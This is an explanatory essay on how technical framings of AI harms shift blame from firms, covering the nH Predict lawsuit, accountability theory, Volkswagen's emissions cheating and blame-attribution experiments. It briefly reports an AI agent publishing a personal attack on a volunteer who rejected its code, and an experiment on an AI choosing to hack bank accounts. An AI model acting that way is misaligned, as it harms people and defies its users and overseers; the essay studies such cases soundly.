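# When Framing AI Harms as Engineering Problems Shifts Responsibility Away from Firms

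## What does it mean to call an AI harm an engineering problem?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, people can usually explain what happened in several ways, and more than one explanation can be true. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to cover a patient. An engineer may trace the refusal to a model that learned from the wrong data, while a former employee may trace it to a manager who gave staff a quota. The patient's lawyer may argue that the insurer broke a promise in the policy. Calling the harm an engineering problem means preferring the engineer's explanation. That preference can matter a good deal to the company, because each explanation suggests different people to question and a different thing to fix.

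A technical framing describes a harm as a property of a system that engineers can explain and fix, such as a bug, a biased dataset, a failed safeguard or a poor design. An institutional framing describes it as the result of an organisation's incentives, staffing, priorities and decisions. A legal framing describes it as the breach of a duty to someone, for which a court or regulator can impose a consequence. All three can apply to the same harm. For example, a model may have a bad dataset because a manager cut the budget for checking it, and the cut may breach a duty of care.

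Ordinary talk about responsibility also conflates causal explanation, blame, accountability, and liability. A causal explanation describes how the harm came about. Blame is the judgment, by the public or a juror, that someone is at fault. Accountability is the obligation to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences, and liability is the legal duty to pay for or remedy the harm. These can occur separately, as when a company publishes a candid technical post-mortem though no court can make it pay, or an insurer settles a claim without explaining anything. The common complaint that engineering talk lets companies avoid responsibility therefore combines several complaints, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

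### Four technical framings

The label "technical" is too broad to be very useful on its own. Four meanings recur in disputes about AI, and they imply that quite different people are responsible.

The mildest meaning is that the harm comes from an isolated fault, or bug. On this view, the system did something its makers did not intend, and a patch will fix it. This places responsibility on only a small part of the developer, the company that built or trained the system, and implies that the rest of the product is sound.

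Describing the machine as autonomous goes further, because it attributes the decision to the system and identifies nobody who can pay or explain. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, business-school researchers Killoran and Park (2026) warn that institutions may deflect questions by suggesting that "the algorithm made the decision", which hides the human judgment in the data, design and deployment. This is one of several ways a technical account can hinder accountability.

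A failed or bypassed safeguard is more ambiguous. A speaker describing the same facts may stress "bypassed", which points to the user who got round the safeguard, or "failed", which points to the developer who built a weak one.

In the last version, the system did what its makers built it to do, and their design choice led to the harm. This points directly to the people who made that choice. Injured people's lawyers tend to look for a design choice because courts already have a doctrine of design defect, meaning a danger that design choices build into every unit of a product.

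Of the six pathways to harm identified in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), only AI failure is a malfunction, or "bug", in the plain sense. Hoffmann derived the pathways from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of over 1,200 incidents and near misses, and then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which arises simply from using a system in a particular setting. Hoffmann concludes that remedies aimed at the model alone could miss the oversight and integration cases in particular.

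Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum. Many incidents fall in the middle, where developers or deployers (the organisations that use a system on other people) neglected to consider the effects or recklessly ignored a danger they could easily have foreseen. Outsiders generally cannot place such a case with certainty because they cannot see how the company made its decisions. Hoffmann therefore assumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. That seems a sensible rule for a researcher who works from press reports, but it favours firms that keep their decisions private, because their cases are classed as unintentional by default.

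### One case, three framings: nH Predict

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth shows how differently the same software can be framed. The tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital. Its owner, naviHealth, began managing such care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans (the privately run form of US federal health insurance for older people) in July 2019. A UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in May 2020, so the developer and deployer belong to the same corporate group, which removes one common argument about whom to sue.

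Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and others brought a class action in federal court in Minnesota.

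The plaintiffs' opening charge in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) is technical. They accuse UnitedHealth of using an AI model, nH Predict, "in place of real medical professionals" and of knowing that the model "has a 90% error rate". The charge presents nH Predict as both faulty and autonomous.

The 90% figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed, and Potter reports a further allegation that only about 0.2% of patients ever appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and the 90% figure would not cover the other 99,800 denials. The true share of wrongful denials could be far below 90% if people with strong cases appeal more often, but it need not be if the sickest patients are the least able to appeal. A reversal also does not necessarily mean that the model made an error, since a person may have made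 the decision or the patient may have supplied new records. Potter also cites figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, when patients and providers contested about 12% of refusals of prior authorisation (approval before treatment) and won more than 80% of the time. A high reversal rate is therefore common in the industry and does not by itself single out this tool, although at least one other large insurer, Humana, used it too. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations about reversal rates and objects that some of the data appears to cover other insurers' plans.

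The institutional version of the case starts with the appeals. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth kept using a tool it knew to be unreliable because so few patients would appeal. They also allege that it answered successful appeals with fresh denials, and paid the few claims that got close to the end of the process so that none would ever reach a judge. Potter adds that, according to internal documents reported by the health news outlet STAT, naviHealth set a 2023 target to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and staff who missed it could be disciplined. If that is right, the model's accuracy hardly matters, because when managers hold staff to a forecast, patients who heal slowly can be cut off even if the forecast is excellent on average.

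UnitedHealth replies that the tool was only a guide and that people made the decisions. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. Only the company's physicians, about 122 people, can deny care, and the company maintains that they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The company calls the software a "care support tool" for planning a patient's discharge.

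Here the patients blame the machine while the company insists that humans make the decisions, which reverses the usual suspicion that a company will blame its machine. Even by the company's account, coordinators use the tool to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient in a nursing facility still qualifies for coverage, though they have the final say on the schedule. Coverage can end at a review, so a tool that guides the timing could affect outcomes without denying anyone coverage, though whether it did is a question of fact.

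In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the case's seven claims because the federal Medicare Act displaces state law on the same subject. The bad faith claim, for instance, would have required the court to decide whether using nH Predict to deny cover was reasonable, and federal rules already govern how insurers make coverage decisions. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth's policy documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions, and a court can decide whether the company kept that promise without ruling on matters that Medicare law governs.

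Whether the insurer kept its promise of physician review depends on whether the tool replaced the physicians, and hardly at all on the tool's error rate. Even replacing them with a flawless tool would break the promise. The harm is also different. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) describes people who paid premiums for a claims-review service and did not get it, which is an injury even to a member who recovered fully.

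The legal framing also determines which engineering facts come to light. In the March *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, the magistrate judge told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, evaluation and pay records for the staff who make care recommendations, and any projections of how much buying naviHealth would save on this kind of care. It need not produce the source code, the underlying data or the rules, because the judge did not see how they were relevant to a contract claim. The lawsuit will quite possibly produce the records that Hoffmann would need to judge intent, but it may never produce a full technical explanation of any mistakes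 the tool made.

In the same order, the judge cited an October 2024 US Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is the most suggestive figure in the dispute, but UnitedHealth began using the tool and the organisation that operates it at the same time, so we can't tell from the increase which of them contributed to it.

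No court has found that nH Predict denied anyone care, that it has a 90% error rate, or that UnitedHealth counted on patients not to appeal. Judge Tunheim took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true in 2025 because the rules require it at that stage, and the magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, expressly left the tool's role in coverage decisions for later. UnitedHealth denied the core allegations again in September 2026. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Commentary often states the allegations as fact. Killoran and Park, for example, summarise the suit by writing that physicians had approved the care "but nH Predict denied it", which is the point in dispute.

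### Causal stories

In 1989, the political scientist Deborah Stone explained why arguments of this kind are hard to settle by investigation alone. Her article, *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, reprinted in a later anthology as Stone (2022), treats accounts of cause as moves in a contest over who must stop, change, compensate or face punishment. She sorts them by whether someone acted on purpose and whether someone wanted the result. In an accident, nobody did either, and nobody is responsible. In a story of intent, someone did both, as when companies chose higher profits over pollution control, an example from the open textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories*. Inadvertence covers deliberate acts with unwanted effects, including careless acts, and usually leads to demands for more care or better information. In a mechanical cause, someone carries out a purpose through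 an instrument with no will of its own, such as a machine or an employee following orders, and whoever set the instrument going is responsible.

The plaintiffs' allegations against UnitedHealth progress from inadvertence to intent. A high error rate alone would suggest inadvertence, in that the company carelessly bought bad software. If the company also knew about the errors and relied on few people appealing, that would suggest intent. The 1% target fits the mechanical type, because staff and software were both carrying out a purpose that managers had set. UnitedHealth disputes the more basic claim that the tool caused the denials.

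The technical framings do not fit neatly into Stone's types, which is part of why people fight over them. A bug can be an accident or carelessness, depending on how much testing the developer did. A design choice can be inadvertent or intentional, depending on what the designers knew. A company treats an autonomous machine as an accident, while someone who asks who switched it on treats it as a mechanical cause. Facts can still rule out some of these stories, and a memo in which developers discussed replacing physicians would rule out several. Until such a memo turns up, or a search fails to find one, the choice between stories is partly a choice about whom to hold responsible.

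A useful test of whether a technical account shifted responsibility is whether it changed who had to explain the harm, pay for it or alter their conduct, compared with the rival account available at the time. This is more useful than asking only whether the account was true or whether the company had a motive for giving it, because a true account can shift responsibility and a self-serving one can fail to. The rival has to be an account that somebody actually gave, or could have given on the facts then known. Otherwise every firm looks as if it has avoided responsibility that only an ideal tribunal would have imposed. The three outcomes need separate answers, since a company may explain a great deal and pay nothing.

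The answers for nH Predict are partial. UnitedHealth has had to explain itself under court order, well before any finding of liability, but nobody has yet had to pay. The company states that its coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation in May 2023, six months before the suit, so the suit cannot be the reason. UnitedHealth had to explain itself because of the contractual argument, which rests on one sentence in the patients' policy documents about who makes the decisions. Federal law has impeded the argument that the tool is unreasonable, and so far that argument has done less for the patients than the contractual one.

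## How can a technical explanation reduce a firm's responsibility?

The standard account of how engineering talk protects companies dates from 1996, when the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and named four barriers to it: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues extended each barrier to machine learning, where a system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

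Nissenbaum's barriers draw on a theory of blame from another philosopher, Joel Feinberg. On this theory, to blame someone for a harm, we have to show that they caused it and that what they did was faulty. The problem of many hands makes it hard to tell who caused the harm, and talk of bugs makes it hard to tell whether anyone was at fault. Blaming the computer replaces a person who can be a moral agent with a thing that can't. Ownership without liability means that the owner doesn't have to answer for the harm even if everyone knows who is to blame.

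### The four barriers in machine learning

Many teams contribute to a large computer system, and it runs on other companies' software and hardware. The people whose actions most directly led to a mishap therefore often did not make the important decisions. Machine learning involves even more groups. One defines the problem and collects the data, another trains the model, and others monitor it after release. A small firm may also build its product on a model that a large company trained for general use. If the small firm's hiring tool turns out to be biased, the firm can blame the large company's model, and the large company can reply that it never meant the model for hiring. Having so many contributors makes such harms harder to trace, but Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing them as "an addressable technical challenge".

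People excuse a firm for bugs they accept as inevitable. As debugging tools improve, though, errors that once looked unavoidable start to look careless. Machine learning has made errors easier to excuse again, because even a good statistical model makes some mistakes, and engineers tend to distrust one that appears to make none.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it performs as promised, the developer can describe each wrong diagnosis as expected. If it performs much worse, the developer can call the shortfall a bug, though the cause may be negligence or a model that generalises poorly to new patients. The developer can also switch between the two excuses. If a patient objects that average accuracy doesn't excuse a particular missed tumour, the developer can call that diagnosis a bug. If the patient rejects that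 explanation too, the developer can reply that the system is working within its specification.

At 94% accuracy, the system would be wrong about 600 of every 10,000 patients, but the figure doesn't show which kinds of error it makes. If 6% of the lesions were malignant, a system that called every lesion harmless would also score 94%. Somebody therefore had to decide which kinds of error to tolerate, how many, and whether a doctor should check the results. The error rate is a property of the model, but releasing the model at that rate was a decision. It may have been a good one. If doctors working alone missed more cancers, the hospital would have been wrong to refuse the tool, and some patients would be harmed without anyone deserving blame.

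A real dispute over COMPAS, a score that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, followed a similar pattern. In 2016, ProPublica reported that the score's error rates differed across racial groups. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that the score was equally accurate for each group, and that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible. Cooper and colleagues treat this reply as scapegoating that blames mathematics instead of the computer. I think that is partly unfair, because the definitions really can conflict. But the conflict only explains why Northpointe couldn't satisfy all of them, not why it chose the one it did, which is what its critics wanted it to defend.

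Firms hardly need a technical explanation to maintain ownership without liability. Software companies keep strong property rights in their products while disclaiming liability in terms that users accept with a click, and they cite trade secrets when outside auditors ask to inspect the products. Cooper and colleagues add a variation for robots and cars, in which the maker blames the user for misusing a product whose instructions or interface were unclear, and they cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

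The barriers that Cooper and colleagues describe are best read as ways an excuse could work, not as evidence of how often firms escape responsibility. Their argument is conceptual, and its clearest example is invented. Testing whether people blame a company less when they can blame its machine requires experiments.

### Narrowing the question to the model

A firm can also lose some of its responsibility without offering any excuse, if everyone agrees to discuss only the model. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) trace this habit to abstraction, the computer science practice of treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. They criticized research on fair algorithms and did not accuse companies of bad faith, but their point also applies fairly easily to companies.

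Their main example is a tool that scores defendants before a bail hearing. The vendor may guarantee that the scores, used with certain thresholds, keep racial disparity below some limit. But judges decide who goes to jail, and they don't always follow the score. Suppose the tool recommends detaining 20% of defendants in each of two groups. Judges accept every recommendation to detain, but they override 10% of the recommendations to release in one group and 30% in the other. They would then detain 28% of the first group and 44% of the second. The tool would still meet the vendor's guarantee, even though the court treated the groups very differently.

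When someone complains about such a court, the vendor can translate the complaint into a number that describes the model. Engineers then improve the number, and the vendor reports the improvement. Every step may be honest, yet nobody has asked what the court told its judges to do with the scores, or whether it should have bought the tool. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to ask the second question the "solutionism trap", because people who start from the technology never consider not building it. They also borrow the term "rhetorical closure" from sociologists of technology, for cases where people redefine a problem so that their existing solution appears to solve it. In the UnitedHealth dispute, a more accurate forecast would address the alleged error rate but not the alleged target that tied staff to the forecast.

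Selbst and colleagues accept that engineers can't avoid abstraction altogether, but suggest that they include at least one human element, such as the judge, in the system they analyze. This demand is modest but useful for accountability, because the analysis then also covers whoever chose to give the judge the tool.

### Blaming the nearest human

A firm that attributes a harm to a bug or statistical error concedes that the machine got something wrong. It can sometimes reduce its responsibility further by showing that the machine worked, because the fault then appears to lie with whoever was operating it. The anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person with limited control over an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, which protects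 the system's reputation.

Elish's most instructive example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall, and the crew never regained control. French investigators described several causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

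The rules for certifying autopilots help to explain why blame settles on pilots. Under the American standards that Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Research on human performance has found that people are bad at sudden takeovers, partly because their skills fade while the automation does the flying. But the certificate covers the autopilot as a piece of software, and nobody certifies the handover between software and pilot. If the handover fails, the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned is the pilot. (Whether meeting a standard should also protect a company in court is a separate question.)

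In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and that Uber's system disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking whenever it controlled the car. Within days of the crash, the local police chief had already suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may well have been careless, since she was reportedly streaming a television programme. Her carelessness and Uber's decision to rely on a bored human as the last safeguard could both have contributed to the crash, but public discussion quickly focused on her carelessness.

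Elish says the concept concerns perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not legal liability. An employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, so blaming an employed driver may divert suspicion from the firm's software without saving the firm much money. Shifting blame to the nearest human benefits the firm more when that person is a customer.

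### Can the barriers fall?

Cooper and colleagues believe that better standards, audits and law can weaken the barriers to accountability. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, think this is too optimistic. They argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions contain nobody who is able to answer for a harm, so no effort within them will produce accountability. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability", meaning that the lack of accountability is built into the arrangement.

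From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they derive 20 such conditions and eight links between groups of them. For example, commercial secrecy makes a system opaque, which makes it harder to oversee in time. Because of these links, they doubt that reformers can remove the barriers one at a time. Even if engineers made a model perfectly transparent, companies that profit from the lack of accountability would still have reason to preserve it. They tested the list on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Nobody could identify the person running it for over a week, so an agent that looks "rogue" may just have an operator who hasn't been found.

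The claim is weaker than it first sounds. Nguyen and colleagues place their conditions on a continuum, and they concede that Nissenbaum's four barriers all lie in the part where existing measures or new rules could restore accountability. No reform can hold the AI system itself to account, because it can't suffer punishment or feel remorse, but that is a reason to look for a company to hold accountable instead. For such cases, Nguyen and colleagues recommend making humans liable regardless of fault. Cooper and colleagues also recommend this approach, known as strict liability, for harms that many people contribute to. The score of 17 needs similar caution. One of the 20 questions is whether the AI system has the characteristics of a natural person, and the answer would be no for any AI product, even if its maker had paid damages.

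The data also cast some doubt on the idea that companies avoid responsibility mainly through rhetoric. Claims that AI is inevitable or too complex to govern appeared in 27 passages from the academic papers but only four from the interviews. The interviewees talked far more about unclear rules and about professionals who had never heard of the standards that applied to them. The paper warns that these counts don't measure how common anything is, and people who work in AI may not notice their own industry's rhetoric. Still, ignorance of the rules could explain a good deal of what looks like strategy to outsiders.

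Barriers have fallen, though sometimes only in part. Cooper and colleagues give the example of algorithmic discrimination. Computer scientists could have dismissed it as a bug or an inherent property of statistics, but they came to expect developers to find and correct it. Selbst and colleagues criticise this same body of research for narrowing fairness to the model. The field therefore weakened one excuse but made it more respectable for firms to treat fairness as a matter of the model alone.

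The Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, is a clearer success because the manufacturer was found to be at fault. Elish suggests this happened because the operators could not see that the machine had malfunctioned and investigators had months to work before the accidents became widely known. Nissenbaum used the same accidents to illustrate the problem of many hands, since so many programmers and executives had contributed that the responsibility of key individuals remained obscure. Both readings can be right, because it can be unclear which people inside a company are to blame even when the company clearly is. Someone suing for compensation often needs to identify only the company.

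### Volkswagen's explanations

A company under pressure may therefore prefer to name some guilty people if doing so keeps the blame from reaching the company. Volkswagen tried this in 2015, after a technical explanation had failed. The software was not AI, but the case allows an unusually direct comparison of three accounts of the same facts. Volkswagen gave a technical account and then one that blamed individuals, and an account that blamed the company followed in a criminal court.

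In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. When they found they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy, they wrote software that detected the official test. The car ran its emissions controls properly during the test and cut them back on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. These facts come mainly from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017).

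In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing the gap between Volkswagen cars' emissions on the road and in the laboratory. The company told regulators that technical issues and unexpected driving conditions caused the gap, according to Representative Diana DeGette's opening statement in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations* (2016). In December 2014 Volkswagen recalled nearly half a million vehicles, partly to resolve the emissions problem. California's regulator then tested the repaired cars and found they still exceeded the limits.

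A promised fix postpones judgment. The firm concedes a fault, which makes it look cooperative, and offers a repair. Engineers need time to design the repair and regulators need time to test it, and a regulator who imposes a penalty before the results arrive can seem unreasonable. Meanwhile, the firm keeps selling. Honest repairs also take time, so delay alone doesn't prove bad faith, and DeGette was still asking in October 2015 whether the recall had been a ruse. The U.S. Department of Justice later said that one software update, which staff had presented as an improvement to durability and emissions, was really used to switch off the emissions controls more quickly on the road.

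Volkswagen's technical explanations delayed regulatory action for more than 18 months. They stopped working when federal and Californian regulators refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels for sale until it explained the emissions. The refusal meant that each month of delay cost Volkswagen money.

Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen's American subsidiary, then appeared before Congress. In his written statement, *Testimony of Michael Horn* (2015), he told the committee that the company had not yet been able to review every aspect of the matter. Under oath he was more definite, saying that the cheating was not a corporate decision. "This was a couple of software engineers who put this in for whatever reason," he said, according to the Lincoln Daily News. Courthouse News reported that he also denied that upper management had known, and confirmed that the company had suspended three people.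 Representative Chris Collins replied that the scheme went "way, way higher", according to The Washington Times (2015). His reasoning was partly about engineering, since the software had helped diesel cars suddenly pass a tough standard and he found it hard to believe that nobody senior had wondered how.

Horn's sentence was partly true, because engineers did write the software, but it left out who approved the work and who hid it. *A Tech Blame Game*, an article from the New England Board of Higher Education (NEBHE), describes the general risk that searching for one person to blame can obscure the wider causes and treat that person unfairly. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies. It admitted that six supervisors had agreed to mislead regulators and customers (BNN Bloomberg, 2017). The Justice Department also said that Volkswagen officials had told engineers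 in 2012 to destroy a document describing the cheating.

Neither of Volkswagen's own explanations reduced its responsibility in the end. The company agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion. It also accepted an outside monitor, changes to its governance and road tests of its cars. The technical explanation did delay this outcome while the cars went on polluting, and it may have made the outcome worse, because lying to regulators was part of the conspiracy charge. The case is poor evidence about how often such explanations fail, however, because firms whose false explanations succeeded don't show up in the record.

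It does suggest that nontechnical explanations can also help evade responsibility. Horn's account blamed individuals and would have stopped at a few employees. Institutional accounts can instead spread the blame so widely that no one is held responsible. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, as Elish recounts, wrote of a "mindset" and of "systemic" problems, but a mindset can't be questioned under oath as a person can. When prosecutors announced the Volkswagen plea, Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates rejected the idea that only a "faceless" corporation had acted. A grand jury indicted six executives and employees the same day.

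Outsiders with the right equipment can sometimes test a technical explanation, which is a disadvantage for a firm that is lying. Volkswagen presented its 2014 recall as a repair for the emissions problem, but California tested the repaired cars and found that they still exceeded the legal limits. Horn's claim about what senior managers knew took longer to disprove, because the evidence was in the company's own documents and its employees' memories. Testing a technical explanation depends largely on whether outsiders can get hold of the system. They could buy a Volkswagen, but a patient can't buy a copy of nH Predict, and the court has so far excused UnitedHealth from handing over its source code.

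## Do people blame the company less when they can blame the machine?

In 2020, Stanford's medical centre included only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians in its first distribution of Covid vaccine, while some administrators and remote workers made the list. The centre's leaders apologised and pointed to "very complex algorithms". Protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks", though some also carried signs reading "We don't trust them". The psychologist Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, treats the episode as a warning that people can blame a machine when they should blame those in charge, but it could equally suggest that people can be angry with both the machine and its operators.

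Psychologists test such claims with vignettes, short invented stories in which they change one detail and compare readers' judgments. The clearest evidence that people blame a company less comes from comparing stories about an algorithm with stories about an employee. There is less evidence that blaming a machine reduces blame for the company that built it, and some of that evidence depends on how the researchers asked the question.

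### When an algorithm replaces an employee

In *When Algorithms Fail*, the marketing researchers Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) asked 403 adults to read about an investment company. Some read that a financial algorithm had made an error that lost clients money, and others read that a financial manager had made the error. The company's average rating was 4.55 when the algorithm was at fault and 3.63 when the manager was. When the story contained no error, ratings did not reliably differ between a company that relied on algorithms and one that relied on employees, so the higher rating did not simply reflect a liking for companies that use algorithms.

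The effect also appeared when people had their own money at stake. In another experiment, 157 American adults read about an electronics company whose Covid fundraising advert had referred to a "Chinese Virus". They could then donate part of their $1.50 fee through the company. Those told that an algorithm had designed the advert gave about 21 cents on average, compared with 8 cents among those told that managers had. But when asked how far a human at the company had caused the error, the algorithm group still averaged 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 in the other group. Most of the algorithm group apparently assumed that a person was behind the mistake but were still more forgiving.

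Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi explain this through mind perception, the degree to which people credit something with the ability to think, intend or feel. People see less intention in an algorithm than in an employee, so they hold it less responsible and judge the brand less harshly. If that is right, the company benefits because people blame the machine less than they would have blamed an employee, which makes "blaming the machine" a misleading name for what happens.

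Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found a similar pattern in eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, published in 2022 as *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. Their samples included Americans recruited online, a roughly representative British sample and staff at Norwegian technology firms. In the first study, 240 Americans read about a recruiter or an algorithm that gave women's CVs lower scores, a story based on a tool that Amazon built and scrapped. Across the studies, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable, mainly because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. Outrage rose when readers learned that male programmers at a company known for sexist practices had written the algorithm. Information about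 the company could therefore restore some of the anger that the technical description had removed.

Other studies have found the opposite. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reports four studies with 1,252 people, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who made the same decision. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between laboratories is unlikely to explain the conflict. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, describes a study of the service industry in which people held a robot less responsible than a human worker for the same mistake, as Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi would predict, but held the company more responsible. People apparently differ in whether they blame the owner when a machine seems incapable of guilt.

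Research on driving also conflicts with the idea that people excuse machines. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) gave 198 people six stories about a driver whose mistake caused a crash, and readers blamed automated drivers more than human ones. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* reports a similar bias against autonomous vehicles in accidents where harm to someone was unavoidable. Neither result shows what people thought of the manufacturer, because the readers were judging the driver.

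People affected by a decision may be more forgiving than those who read about it. According to *For Me or Against Me?*, people react less negatively to an unfavourable decision about themselves when an AI system makes it, because they think the decision is fairer. Their reaction could matter more to a company than the opinions of bystanders, since the person it turned down is the most likely to complain.

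### Giving the machine a personality

Firms often give their software a name and a friendly manner, and critics worry that this helps them avoid responsibility. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the risks of describing AI in human terms, repeats the worry but adds that controlled research still has to establish how much such descriptions matter. Experiments so far have produced conflicting results.

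Joo's three studies come closest to showing that a human-like machine can act as a scapegoat. In the first, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of mind they saw in the AI, on a seven-point scale, they assigned about four percentage points more responsibility to the AI and three fewer to the company. This is only a correlation, so in the later studies Joo varied the description of the AI. In one, 163 people read about an AI described either without personal details or as "Tay", a tall 30-year-old man with a dog and a fondness for hiking. This time they rated each party separately. They blamed Tay more than the plain version but did not blame the company less.

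Joo then ran a study that again measured blame in percentages. In it, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Naming the AI Tony and giving it a guitar raised its share of the blame and lowered the company's. Both effects were modest, at roughly a third of a standard deviation. The drop in the company's share was barely significant in a one-tailed test (p = .045), which looks for an effect in only one direction, and would not have been significant in the more common two-tailed test. Even when the AI had a name and a guitar, the company received more blame than the AI.

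The scapegoating may therefore result partly from measuring blame as a share of the total. Suppose someone rates the company's fault at 5 out of 7 and the AI's at 1. If a human-like description raises the AI's rating to 3 and leaves the company's at 5, the company's share falls from 83% to 63%, though this person blames it as much as before. Joo acknowledges that the result is sensitive to the measure and urges caution. Shares are more relevant when people have to divide fault, as jurors sometimes do, and separate ratings are more relevant when people can blame everyone fully, as newspaper readers can.

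Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that consumers were less forgiving of a brand when its algorithm was human-like. According to the publisher's summary, they were also less forgiving when the algorithm used machine learning or did subjective or interactive work, because these features make it seem more human. Today's chatbots have all of these features, so consumers may not be as forgiving with them as they were with plain "algorithms".

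In *Sorry, Siri*, a business-school news story by Brooks, Srinivasan recommends that companies highlight technological supervision of their algorithms, because the researchers found that consumers reacted less negatively to an error when technology supervised the algorithm. If companies use human supervisors, Srinivasan suggests that "it may be wiser to not publicize it". A company that followed this advice would improve its reputation by not mentioning the people an investigator would most want to question.

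The largest recent test, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), found almost no effect of wording. It analysed responses from 815 Americans, most of whom read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plainer language. For example, one version described recommendation systems as "strongly influencing" what people buy, while the other described companies as using the systems to do so. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms. When the researchers pooled the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect on any of these rankings.

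This counts against the idea that a few human-like verbs in the press protect companies, but it doesn't refute Joo. Hou and colleagues varied the background reading, whereas Joo varied the description of the system that did the harm. The rankings may also be hard to change. A separate group read articles about catastrophic AI risks and became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, yet their rankings of users and developers hardly changed. The researchers also point out that a single session can't measure what years of such language might do.

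### The user and the developer

If people do blame the machine less, they can shift that blame to the user as well as the company. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments about an AI system that makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. Readers scored each party separately from 0 to 100. In an experiment with about 160 people, those who read that the user had ordered the hacking gave the user 87 for blame and the AI 47. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, the scores were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI.

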